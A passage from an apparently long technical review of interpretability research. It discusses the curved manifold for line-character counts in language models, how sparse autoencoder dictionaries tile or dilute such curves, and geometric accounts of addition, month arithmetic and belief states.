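Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The strengths of ten features give the count, apart from reconstruction error, and so does a position on the curve. An attention head can also be described in either way, by how strongly it connects each pair of features or by how far it turns the curve.

The geometric description is simpler. If ten features for the count interact with ten for the line width, a researcher has 100 connections to examine in each head, or 300 across three heads. The geometric description consists mainly of an offset for each head. Gurnee and colleagues call the unnecessary detail a *complexity tax*. They consider finding a list of features and connections an achievement, and the list may be true, but the explanation it gives can be much more complicated than the model requires.

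They avoided the tax only for quantities that a program could label exactly. They found the curves by hand, which took researchers a lot of time, and they call the result an existence proof rather than a general recipe. They had only the features for the parts of the computation that involve meaning, such as the choice of "aluminum". They also don't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the next word is several tokens long.

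The curve of averages also pools all line widths, so it doesn't show how three features in one of the dictionaries differed. All three responded to roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at all line widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the end of the line.

### Did every dictionary divide the curve alike?

Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes and found count features with very similar ranges, including the widening at higher counts. They call this division of the curve "in some sense canonical". If a larger dictionary had cut the curve into more and shorter pieces, the ten features would have reflected the size of the dictionary more than anything in the model.

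They suggest that the start of the line anchors the features, because a count cannot go below zero. This would fit the weekday study, where the artificial circle had no starting point and two training runs divided it differently. But the evidence comes from one variable in one model, and some features did split according to line width. Bhalla and colleagues found that other dictionaries often scattered a manifold over fragmented and redundant groups of atoms.

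### The curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the study on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, trained linear probes for the count at each layer, and applied PCA to the averages at the layer where the probe did best.

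| Model | Best layer for the probe | R² of the probe | Variance of averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The stronger models had smooth curves on which the counts lay in order, so the basic result is not unique to Claude. But the best layer was never one of the first two, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found an accurate count after layer 1. Three components usually held nearly all the variance, while Claude's curve had a clear structure in six.

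GPT-2 was the main failure. Its four sizes predicted between 12 and 20 per cent of newlines correctly, and its curve was much less regular. Size does not explain the low accuracy, because Pythia 410M, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 64 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that GPT-2 saw too little text with fixed line widths during training.

In Gemma 3 4B, three components accounted for 98 per cent of the variance among the averages, the highest figure in the table, but the probe explained less than half the variance in the count. Averages can mislead because they can form a simple curve even when individual activations scatter widely around it, or when the count does not rise steadily along any one direction.

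They also looked for position features in published sparse autoencoders for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. In all three, the peaks of the 20 atoms that varied most with position were spread across nearly the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these atoms often missed their connection with position, much as the researchers at Anthropic could not identify their own position features by reading examples. When Sinii and Balagansky projected the average activations onto the space spanned by selected atoms, the curves for Llama and Gemma 2 hardly changed. This is an easier test than the one on Claude, because a projection can combine the atoms' directions in any proportions, while a reconstruction has to use the strengths that the encoder computes.

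Sinii and Balagansky did not test whether any of these models use the curve, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did so for Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Their probe also worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance among the averages. Removing those components made the model break lines much further from the correct place at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

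They then trained a small set of added weights to move the count closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct newlines. The average error in line-break position fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on newlines reduced it to 4.6 but barely changed how well the activations fitted the helix. Line breaks can therefore improve without a more regular helix, although training towards one also improved them.

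It is not sufficient either. When the researchers copied only the improved positions on the helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9 characters, so training must also have changed something the model uses outside those three dimensions. This is consistent with the patch in Claude, which moved the count to a different value instead of making the same value more exact. But a clear curve and an ablation that hurts performance can still give an incomplete account of the behaviour.

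### Does the pattern extend to other quantities?

Gurnee and colleagues found similar features and rippled curves for the rows and columns of tables. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in table positions, bracket depth, code indentation and the size of numbers. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, with mixed results.

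They report one-dimensional manifolds for table columns and bracket depth because a single component held more than 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. This differs from the finding in Claude. Even points spread evenly along a half-circle have only 84 per cent of their variance in one component, so these averages lie closer to a straight line than to a strongly bent curve. For brackets in the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical in direction, and the average for depth 0 differed from them. If all the averages but one coincided, a single component would hold all the variance even if the depths were in no order.

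Numerical size did not fit the pattern, since it needed four or five components and its values showed no clear order in them. Some attention heads in Qwen3 4B strongly rearranged the indentation levels while keeping them in order, as in the line-break study, but the heads in the Gemma models rearranged them much less. Bassi and Tomar found that their patches reduced the accuracy of probes, but they did not test whether the patches changed the models' predictions. The character count may therefore be an unusually clean case, as Gurnee and colleagues suspected when they recommended choosing tasks that a model performs often and well.

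### What can the failed first attempt prove?

The study shows that features can lead researchers to a shape they had missed. It can't show how often this happens, because the comparison had no controls. The same people made both attempts, so they began the second knowing what had already failed. They also had an attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another and so gives much more information than a list of features. They don't report how long they spent on the first attempt.

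The first attempt also did not fully test the geometry-first order. The researchers began with probes that looked for a number along one direction, which assume a straight line. Averaging the activations by character count and applying PCA would have revealed the curve, since that is how Gurnee and colleagues eventually plotted it. Todd and colleagues found it in Llama the same way, without any dictionary, but they knew from the earlier study which variable to label. The features mainly helped to identify the variables and the tokens that carried them. This supports using features for discovery, but it doesn't show whether they are a better way to study a shape once the variable is known.

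A later study, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), did find the mechanism by patching. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. In requests such as "a 10-word sentence", they replaced the activation at the token "-word" with the one from a request for a shorter sentence. Doing this in layers 4 to 18 strongly raised the score for ending the sentence at the shorter length. Doing it after layer 18 had almost no effect, so some part of layer 18 had to be reading the length.

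Only three attention heads in layer 18 took noticeable information from that token, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached its end. The researchers then gave the model several random strings of equal length. The keys encoded the length of the earlier strings and the queries encoded the position in the current string, and both lay on curves. For two of the three heads, the curves lined up where the position equalled the length, with the same ringing as in Claude.

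The researchers didn't use a dictionary, but their search was much easier than the first attempt on line breaks. The length appeared at a known token in the prompt, and two of the three researchers had worked on the earlier study and knew what such a mechanism might look like.

Dunefsky and colleagues also made a discovery that would usually require a dictionary. They averaged the output of layer 18's attention at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence, subtracted the average at other positions, and used the result as a probe on 10,000 samples of unlabelled text. It responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cryptographic hashes, table cells and DNA sequences. The DNA sequences gave them the idea of testing strings of equal length. A probe can therefore reveal uses of a mechanism that nobody had thought to look for, if researchers already understand one task well enough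 to build the probe.

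## What does a feature dictionary do to a curved shape?

The main objection to the features-first order is that training a dictionary, the first step, may break up the shapes that the second step is meant to find. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ten features each covered one stretch of a single curve. A circle shows why this can happen.

### Covering a circle with atoms

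Take a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, and a dictionary with n atoms spaced evenly around it. Suppose only one atom may be active at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest atom, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The worst points lie halfway between two atoms, where φ is π/n, so

largest squared error = sin²(π/n)

The error is 0.19 for seven atoms and 0.05 for fourteen. Each doubling of the number of atoms cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding atoms continues to improve the fit. The result is *tiling*, in which many atoms cover one manifold and each is active on a small region of it.

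If two neighbouring atoms may be active together, every point between them is exactly a weighted sum of the two, so the error is zero for any n of at least three. A dictionary limited to two active atoms therefore gains no accuracy from a fourth atom. Extra atoms still lower the usual penalty on total strength, because the two strengths add up to 1/cos(π/n) at the halfway point, which falls towards 1 as n grows.

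| Atoms | Largest squared error, one active | Largest total strength, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 28 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the first case. If the number of active atoms is no larger than the number of independent directions in which one can move along a shape, then some points that lie close together must use different sets of atoms. A circle has one such direction, so a limit of one atom forces a switch somewhere and a limit of two does not. A flat patch can be an exception when the two numbers are equal, since two atoms can span all of it. Real dictionaries allow far more than two active atoms, but all the concepts in an activation have to share them.

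Tiling breaks up a curve only if the network represents the values between the atoms. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays are seven discrete states, seven atoms can reconstruct all of them without error, and one atom per day is the correct description. The objection to tiling is stronger for continuous quantities such as age, temperature and colour.

### Do common shapes use up the atoms?

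Atoms that tile one shape are not available for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether common manifolds could absorb so many atoms that a dictionary misses rarer features. They treated training as a problem of dividing N atoms among the features. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ atoms, then

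expected loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

Each L is the loss on one feature, including the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The formula assumes that each atom is used for only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

For a discrete feature that is either present or absent, the first atom removes the reconstruction error and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of N atoms therefore has one atom for each of the N most common features, and a larger dictionary represents more features. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling slowly as atoms are added. Michaud and colleagues assume that it falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of atoms given to the manifold, and that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)).

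The saving from the n-th atom on a common manifold then shrinks as n^(−(1+β)), while the saving from the first atom on the i-th feature shrinks as i^(−(1+α)). The best division of atoms balances the two. If β is larger than α, the number of features captured grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the share of atoms that capture a new feature falls towards zero. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α, and the rest were discrete. A dictionary of 100 million atoms captured only 3 million features, because about 97 per cent of its atoms went to the manifold.

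Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions are a greater danger than circles. In the calculation above, the error on a circle falls as 1/n², which corresponds to a β of 2, and the loss soon stops improving. When Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on an artificial circle, the loss levelled off after a few dozen atoms. For the hollow spheres, β was about 0.05, and some spheres were still taking up more atoms at 10,000.

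Nobody knows α for a real network. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly the frequencies of atoms fall off in two published dictionaries for Gemma models. They found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But this conflicts with their formula, in which the slope is −(1+α), so taken literally these slopes would make α negative, on the harmless side of the threshold. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, put α between 0.07 and 0.34.

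Michaud and colleagues also found a strong counterargument to their own worry that thousands of atoms could crowd onto a low-dimensional shape. When the artificial points varied in their distance from zero, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension of the subspace, one for each direction along each axis. Real features do vary in intensity, which is why the weekday circle looks more like a cone. If atoms were crowding together in a real model, many should also point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Few did in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one the researchers checked, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. Such close pairs were more common in the image classifier InceptionV1, although they may be duplicates.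 The researchers leave open whether the crowding happens in real models.

### Each type of dictionary assumes a geometry

The effect of intensity probably comes from the encoder. A ReLU atom is active wherever the activation's inner product with the atom's encoder direction exceeds a threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.62 makes an atom active within 51 degrees of its direction, which suits a ring of seven. At twice the intensity, the same atom is active within 72 degrees, and at half the intensity it is never active. No single threshold produces narrow tiles at every intensity. A TopK encoder without thresholds picks the atoms with the largest inner products, and doubling the intensity does not change which ones those are. It might therefore go on tiling where a ReLU dictionary stops, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries. (JumpReLU sets a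 strength to zero unless it passes a learned minimum.)

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for dictionaries in general. It defines an atom's *receptive field* as the set of activations on which the atom is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an atom can be specific to a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from all others. For TopK, the receptive field is a collection of wedges that fan out from the origin, so concepts must differ in angle for atoms to separate them. TopK also uses the same number of atoms on every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

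They tested the first assumption with clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. A flat boundary could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those close to it. They measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 if an atom is active on all of a cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on a cluster far from the origin and never more than 0.5 on one near it. For the second assumption, they used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, and the clusters' dimensions ranged from 6 to 126. TopK dictionaries explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when the number of active atoms exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries mostly avoided this problem by using more atoms for the larger clusters.

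*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a shorter summary of the work, goes further and claims that an atom will never be active for a concept that violates the dictionary's assumptions. The effect in the experiments was milder, since the ReLU atoms were active on the cluster near the middle, but also on other clusters. A researcher would find an atom with a muddled description rather than no atom at all.

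Their alternative, SpaDE, makes each atom a point instead of a direction. An atom's strength depends on how close the activation is to the point, and all the strengths add up to 1. Its best atoms scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane, and it covered the parts of speech in a small language model with compact groups of points. But these tests used concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb, and not concepts that can occur together, such as a sentence being formal and being about Monday.

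Bhalla and colleagues prove that points cannot separate concepts that add together. Suppose every activation is the sum of a position on the circle of days and a position on a curve for formality. A point close to the data must represent some combination of the two, such as "Monday in a formal text". It therefore lies off the circle by roughly the length of the formality part, so no selection of points represents the days alone. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance, while dictionaries built on directions explained at least 84 per cent.

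Lubana and colleagues point out that standard sparse autoencoder training also assumes each token's activation is independent of the ones before it. Yet in the language models they studied, up to about 80 per cent of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the activations of preceding tokens. The number of dimensions that activations occupy also grew steadily through a text, whereas standard training assumes that the autoencoder needs about as many atoms at the end as at the beginning.

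They therefore split each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a new part, and applied a sparsity limit only to the new part. On web text, this method and a BatchTopK dictionary, which limits the average number of active atoms, both explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations. In stories, however, the predicted part traced a smooth curve from one event to the next, while standard dictionaries mostly grouped tokens by the word itself. When a prompt listed the steps of a random walk around a small network of words, only the predicted part recovered the network's layout. Some of the curve's smoothness is built in, because the predicted parts of neighbouring tokens are computed from nearly the same earlier tokens. A running average of past activations would have been a useful comparison.

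### Capture, shattering and dilution

The fullest study of how dictionaries treat curved shapes is by Bhalla and colleagues. They use the generalised linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of points on manifolds, as a working model, without claiming that networks obey it exactly. They call it the *additive mixture of manifolds*. The weekday data give it some support. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and found that activations for the same day were widely scattered, by 0.65 of the circle's radius. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. The preceding text had mostly added the same vector whatever the day, as the model requires.

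A manifold's own dimension is the number of ways to move along it, and k is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains it. For a circle, the first is one and k is two. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a fixed group of about k atoms rebuilds all of it. In *shattering*, each region has its own atom or small set of atoms, with little overlap. In *dilution*, several atoms are active at every point, their ranges overlap heavily, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

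| | Atoms for the whole shape | Atoms active at one point | How pairs of atoms behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | The same group everywhere | They are active together |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or a few, different in each region | They exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several, changing gradually | Some of each |

Their theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose some k atoms span the manifold's subspace, the cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error on the manifold is small. Then an idealised encoder, which picks atoms one at a time and refits their strengths, will rebuild the manifold from those k atoms with an error of similar size.

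These conditions are demanding. For a circle, the cosines must stay below 1/3, but neighbours in a ring of seven have a cosine of 0.62, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary that already tiles the circle. The idealised encoder can also use negative strengths, which a real one cannot. With only positive strengths, a circle around zero needs at least three atoms instead of two. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary could capture a manifold, but not that training will produce such a dictionary.

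To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, six of each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 atoms, with between 3 and 25 active at a time. For each manifold, they then picked the few atoms whose directions best explained it and measured how much of its variance those atoms reconstructed, using the strengths the encoder computed.

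The manifolds shattered when very few atoms were active and were diluted when many were. Capture was best in between, and Bhalla and colleagues put the peak at about four active atoms. That is surprisingly low, because the manifolds' subspaces have about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four manifolds at once should take ten or eleven atoms. They also measured how clearly the atoms fell into groups that matched the manifolds. This was best with between 8 and 16 active atoms, which fits the arithmetic better. By either measure, the right setting depends on how many concepts are present at once, which nobody knows for a real network.

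### Curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The atoms in a Matryoshka dictionary form nested groups, so part of the dictionary also works alone. Most of the dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and those with a set limit on active atoms allowed 64, 128 or 256 at a time. The researchers tested them on nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age, day, year and sentence length, using sentences where the concept's value was known.

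The variance explained kept rising as the researchers allowed more atoms, and levelled off only well beyond the dimension of the manifold. A handful of atoms would have been enough for each shape if the dictionaries had captured it. The researchers conclude that current dictionaries dilute curved concepts. Part of the excess is unavoidable, because strengths cannot be negative and a shape that surrounds zero therefore needs more atoms than dimensions. The variance they report is also averaged over manifolds and dictionary types, so it could hide a type that captured one particular shape.

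Most single atoms were active over a limited range of values, and their strength rose and fell smoothly within it. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives the example of temperature, where an atom labelled as being about cold weather covers one end of the manifold and an atom for extreme heat covers the other. Both labels are accurate, but a researcher couldn't tell from either one that the two atoms belong to the same scale.

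Not every atom was a tile in this sense. Most dictionaries trained on years had some atoms for the final digit and others for the decade. An atom that responds to 1903, 1913 and 1923 does not cover a single region of the curve. It may still be a real feature of how the model represents years, and if so, the dictionary has found structure that a smooth plot of the years would hide.

Whether dilution damages anything again depends on whether the model uses the values in between. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations at layer 19 in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, and the model's answers changed smoothly for both days and temperatures. But the result of steering between days can depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues saw abrupt changes when they steered at layer 2, where later layers could still pull each point towards one day or another, and smooth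 changes when they steered at layer 28, close to the output. Because layer 19 lies between these, smooth changes there are only weak evidence that the model represents days as a continuum. It is safer to assume a continuum for temperature and age, where intermediate values plainly exist, although nobody has tested them by steering at an early layer.

### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If a shape is spread over many atoms, a researcher has to work out which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this from the pattern of activity alone. They record each atom as sᵢ = +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

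p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all atoms)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how atoms i and j affect each other after accounting for all the other atoms. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Two atoms that are active together only because each tends to be active with a third should have a coupling near zero, though their plain correlation could be high.

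Atoms that capture a shape have positive couplings, and atoms that shatter it have negative ones. The method therefore groups atoms whose couplings are strongly positive or strongly negative. It keeps a group if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its atoms' strengths, as they should for a low-dimensional shape.

When applied to a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama, the method recovered, without labels, groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which seems to represent the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues did not intervene on that shape, so this interpretation is still a hypothesis.

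They also compared five ways of measuring whether two atoms belong together. They took the three most important atoms for each of colours, days and temperature, and checked whether atoms for the same concept scored higher with one another than with the rest. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that the other is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues used to find the circles of days, months and years, failed to separate them.

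Several differences between the studies could explain this. The most important may be that Engels and colleagues needed high cosine similarity only between neighbours in a chain, whereas Bhalla and colleagues needed it between every pair among three selected atoms.

The selection may have worked against that. In their reconstruction tests, they picked atoms one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones had missed. If they chose these three in the same way, the rule would favour atoms that point in different directions. In a ring of seven, once the first atom is chosen, its neighbour covers 61 per cent of what is left and the next atom along covers 95 per cent. The rule would skip the neighbour and take the next atom, whose cosine with the first atom is −0.22. Cosine similarity would then fail on the ring, even though a chain of neighbours connects it.

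The concepts also differ. Atoms for Monday and Tuesday probably share a "day of the week" component, which raises their cosine, while atoms for cold weather and extreme heat may share much less.

Grouping atoms by whether they are active together can also miss a shape. Engels and colleagues considered measuring co-occurrence with Jaccard similarity, which is zero for two atoms that are never active together, so it would miss a circle with a separate atom for each day. They expected a large improvement from linking atoms by whichever was higher, cosine or Jaccard similarity. Cosine similarity would then link atoms that are never active together, provided that they point in similar directions.

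An Ising model can in principle detect exclusion directly, but this takes a great deal of text. If two unrelated atoms are each active on one token in 10,000, they should appear together on about one token in 100 million. That is about five times in 500 million tokens, so finding none is only modest evidence that they exclude each other. A dictionary of 32,768 atoms also has more than 500 million pairs to check. The comparison by Bhalla and colleagues used nine atoms already known to matter. A fair test would run both methods on the same full dictionary and count how many known shapes each recovers.

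Once a group of atoms is known, the shape is easier to recover than dilution might suggest. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the days and the colours using only three atoms for each. Rebuilding the activations from the atoms' strengths gave a rough version of the shape, while projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the three atoms gave a much more faithful one. The atoms therefore spanned roughly the right subspace, and most of the distortion came from their strengths. A researcher can use the atoms to identify the subspace, then project the original activations onto it to see the shape. This still depends on finding the right group, and Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround because dilution blurs the pattern of activity that the grouping relies on. Goodfire is working on methods that look for manifolds from the start.

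### Unstable atoms and brittle steering

Bhalla and colleagues think curved shapes explain two of the most common complaints about sparse autoencoders. The first is that different training runs find different atoms. Atoms can tile a circle equally well from any starting angle, as they did in the two runs on Engels and colleagues' artificial circle.

They tested part of this by comparing dictionaries of different types. The atoms' directions matched poorly, as did their activity on ordinary text. On sentences that varied along one known manifold, however, the dictionaries arranged the values in very similar ways, as one would expect if the shape is real and the way the atoms tile it is arbitrary. But they did not compare repeated runs of the same type of dictionary, which is what the original complaint was about.

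Curved shapes can't be the only cause either. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, every feature was a single direction, and several types of dictionary still returned mostly wrong atoms. A curve also doesn't always lead to arbitrary tiles, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve for Claude's character count in much the same way.

The other complaint is that steering with a single atom has weak or unpredictable effects. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1 with one atom per day, the activation is at Monday, and a researcher adds Tuesday's atom with strength 1. The result points halfway between the two days and has a length of 1.8, far outside the circle. Adding Thursday's atom instead, three days away, gives a length of only 0.45, close to the centre, where the activation hardly represents any day. To reach Thursday, the researcher also has to remove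 Monday's atom.

Steering would be brittle whether the days are a continuum or seven separate states, so brittleness is not evidence of a curved manifold in particular. It does show that the atoms have to be changed together. Bhalla and colleagues steered the model using averages of labelled activations, and have not yet shown that a group of atoms found without labels would work any better than a single atom.

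## What can be learned by starting from the geometry?

Researchers who start from the geometry have to choose which inputs to compare without a dictionary of features. They can instead use labels, a variable whose value they know exactly, or a theory of what the network ought to compute. The strongest results from this approach come from tasks where one of these was unusually good.

### Numbers on a helix

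A number has an exact label, its value. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three language models add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that solved 80.5 per cent of the problems.

They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and treated each coordinate of the activation as a signal that changes with the number. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Between 0 and 99, the first principal component also rose almost in a straight line. They combined these patterns in one formula:

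activation for a ≈ C × (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄))

C is a matrix of coefficients that they fitted by regression, and the four periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose 100 partly because people count in base 10. With a single period, the formula describes a helix, which goes round a circle as it climbs. With four, each number has a position on each of four circles and a height on one shared line. On the circle of period 10, for example, 36 has the same position as 6 and 16.

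To test the fit, they gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the value the formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with the whole activation, principal components, and a polynomial in *a*.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
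| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than principal components, even though principal components adapt to whatever the activations contain. It did worse on three of the other tasks, so it must leave out something the model uses there. Fitting the formula to the numbers in a random order gave a result with no causal relevance, which suggests that the helix doesn't succeed just because it has enough terms to fit any arrangement. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

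Circles make addition easy because angles add. On the circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. The sum, 95, ends in 5. The circle of period 100 gives the sum's rough size in the same way.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. In their account, the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process each token separately) in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the formula for the sum alone reproduced the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

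The discrete features that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found for the same sum, 36 + 59, fit this account well. The feature for a final digit of 5 could be one of ten tiles on the circle of period 10, and the feature for rough size could be a tile on a circle with a longer period. The geometric account is shorter, because one rule covers all ten final digits. But it required someone to choose addition, label every number and guess the form of the curve, while the features came from a dictionary that wasn't built for arithmetic. The two groups studied different models, so we can't be sure they were describing the same mechanism.

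### The same adder for months and hours

If a model adds numbers by rotating around circles, it might add months by rotating around the circle of months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested this idea against the main alternative in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model could rotate halfway around the circle and land on February. Or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February. Only the second method requires the model to distinguish 14 from 2.

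The researchers started from a causal hypothesis with three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the number to add worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work. The model therefore seems to do the sum in that MLP, at the last token. The researchers could not reliably find a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25.

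A search trained to make swaps succeed may find a subspace that merely steers the output. Swaps between tasks are better evidence, because no subspace was trained for them. Moving the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as often as it normally gets such questions right. In the other direction, a question about August made a plain addition prompt produce 14. These patches worked in over 60 per cent of cases, counting an odd error in which the model answered 114. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. Even on month questions that it answered wrongly, 63 per cent of patches revealed the correct sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* thus makes a strong case that the model does not add on the circle of twelve.

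The researchers started from the geometry and then used it to identify individual neurons. They looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write into the subspace for the answer, and found 28, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period.

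The account covers only forward addition in one model, and the researchers did not examine how the model converts 14 into February. When they steered the answer by moving the sum around its circles, they had to use ten times the natural radius, so these circles may not contain all the information that later layers use.

### A shape predicted from theory

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) knew what shape to expect before they looked at the residual stream, the activations that pass from layer to layer. They trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Because they had designed the process, they could calculate what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state after any sequence of tokens.

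One simple process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its hidden state is its position in this cycle. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the random bit comes next. One who has seen only "10" thinks that the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. Both observers therefore consider 0 and 1 equally likely for the next bit, but the first is certain that the bit after it will be 0, while the second gives this a probability of one quarter.

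In general, if η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, the belief after a new token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal within the triangle.

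Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the network's 64-dimensional final activations to these beliefs, and the fractal appeared. Regression from so many dimensions might produce the expected picture from almost any data, so they ran two checks. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

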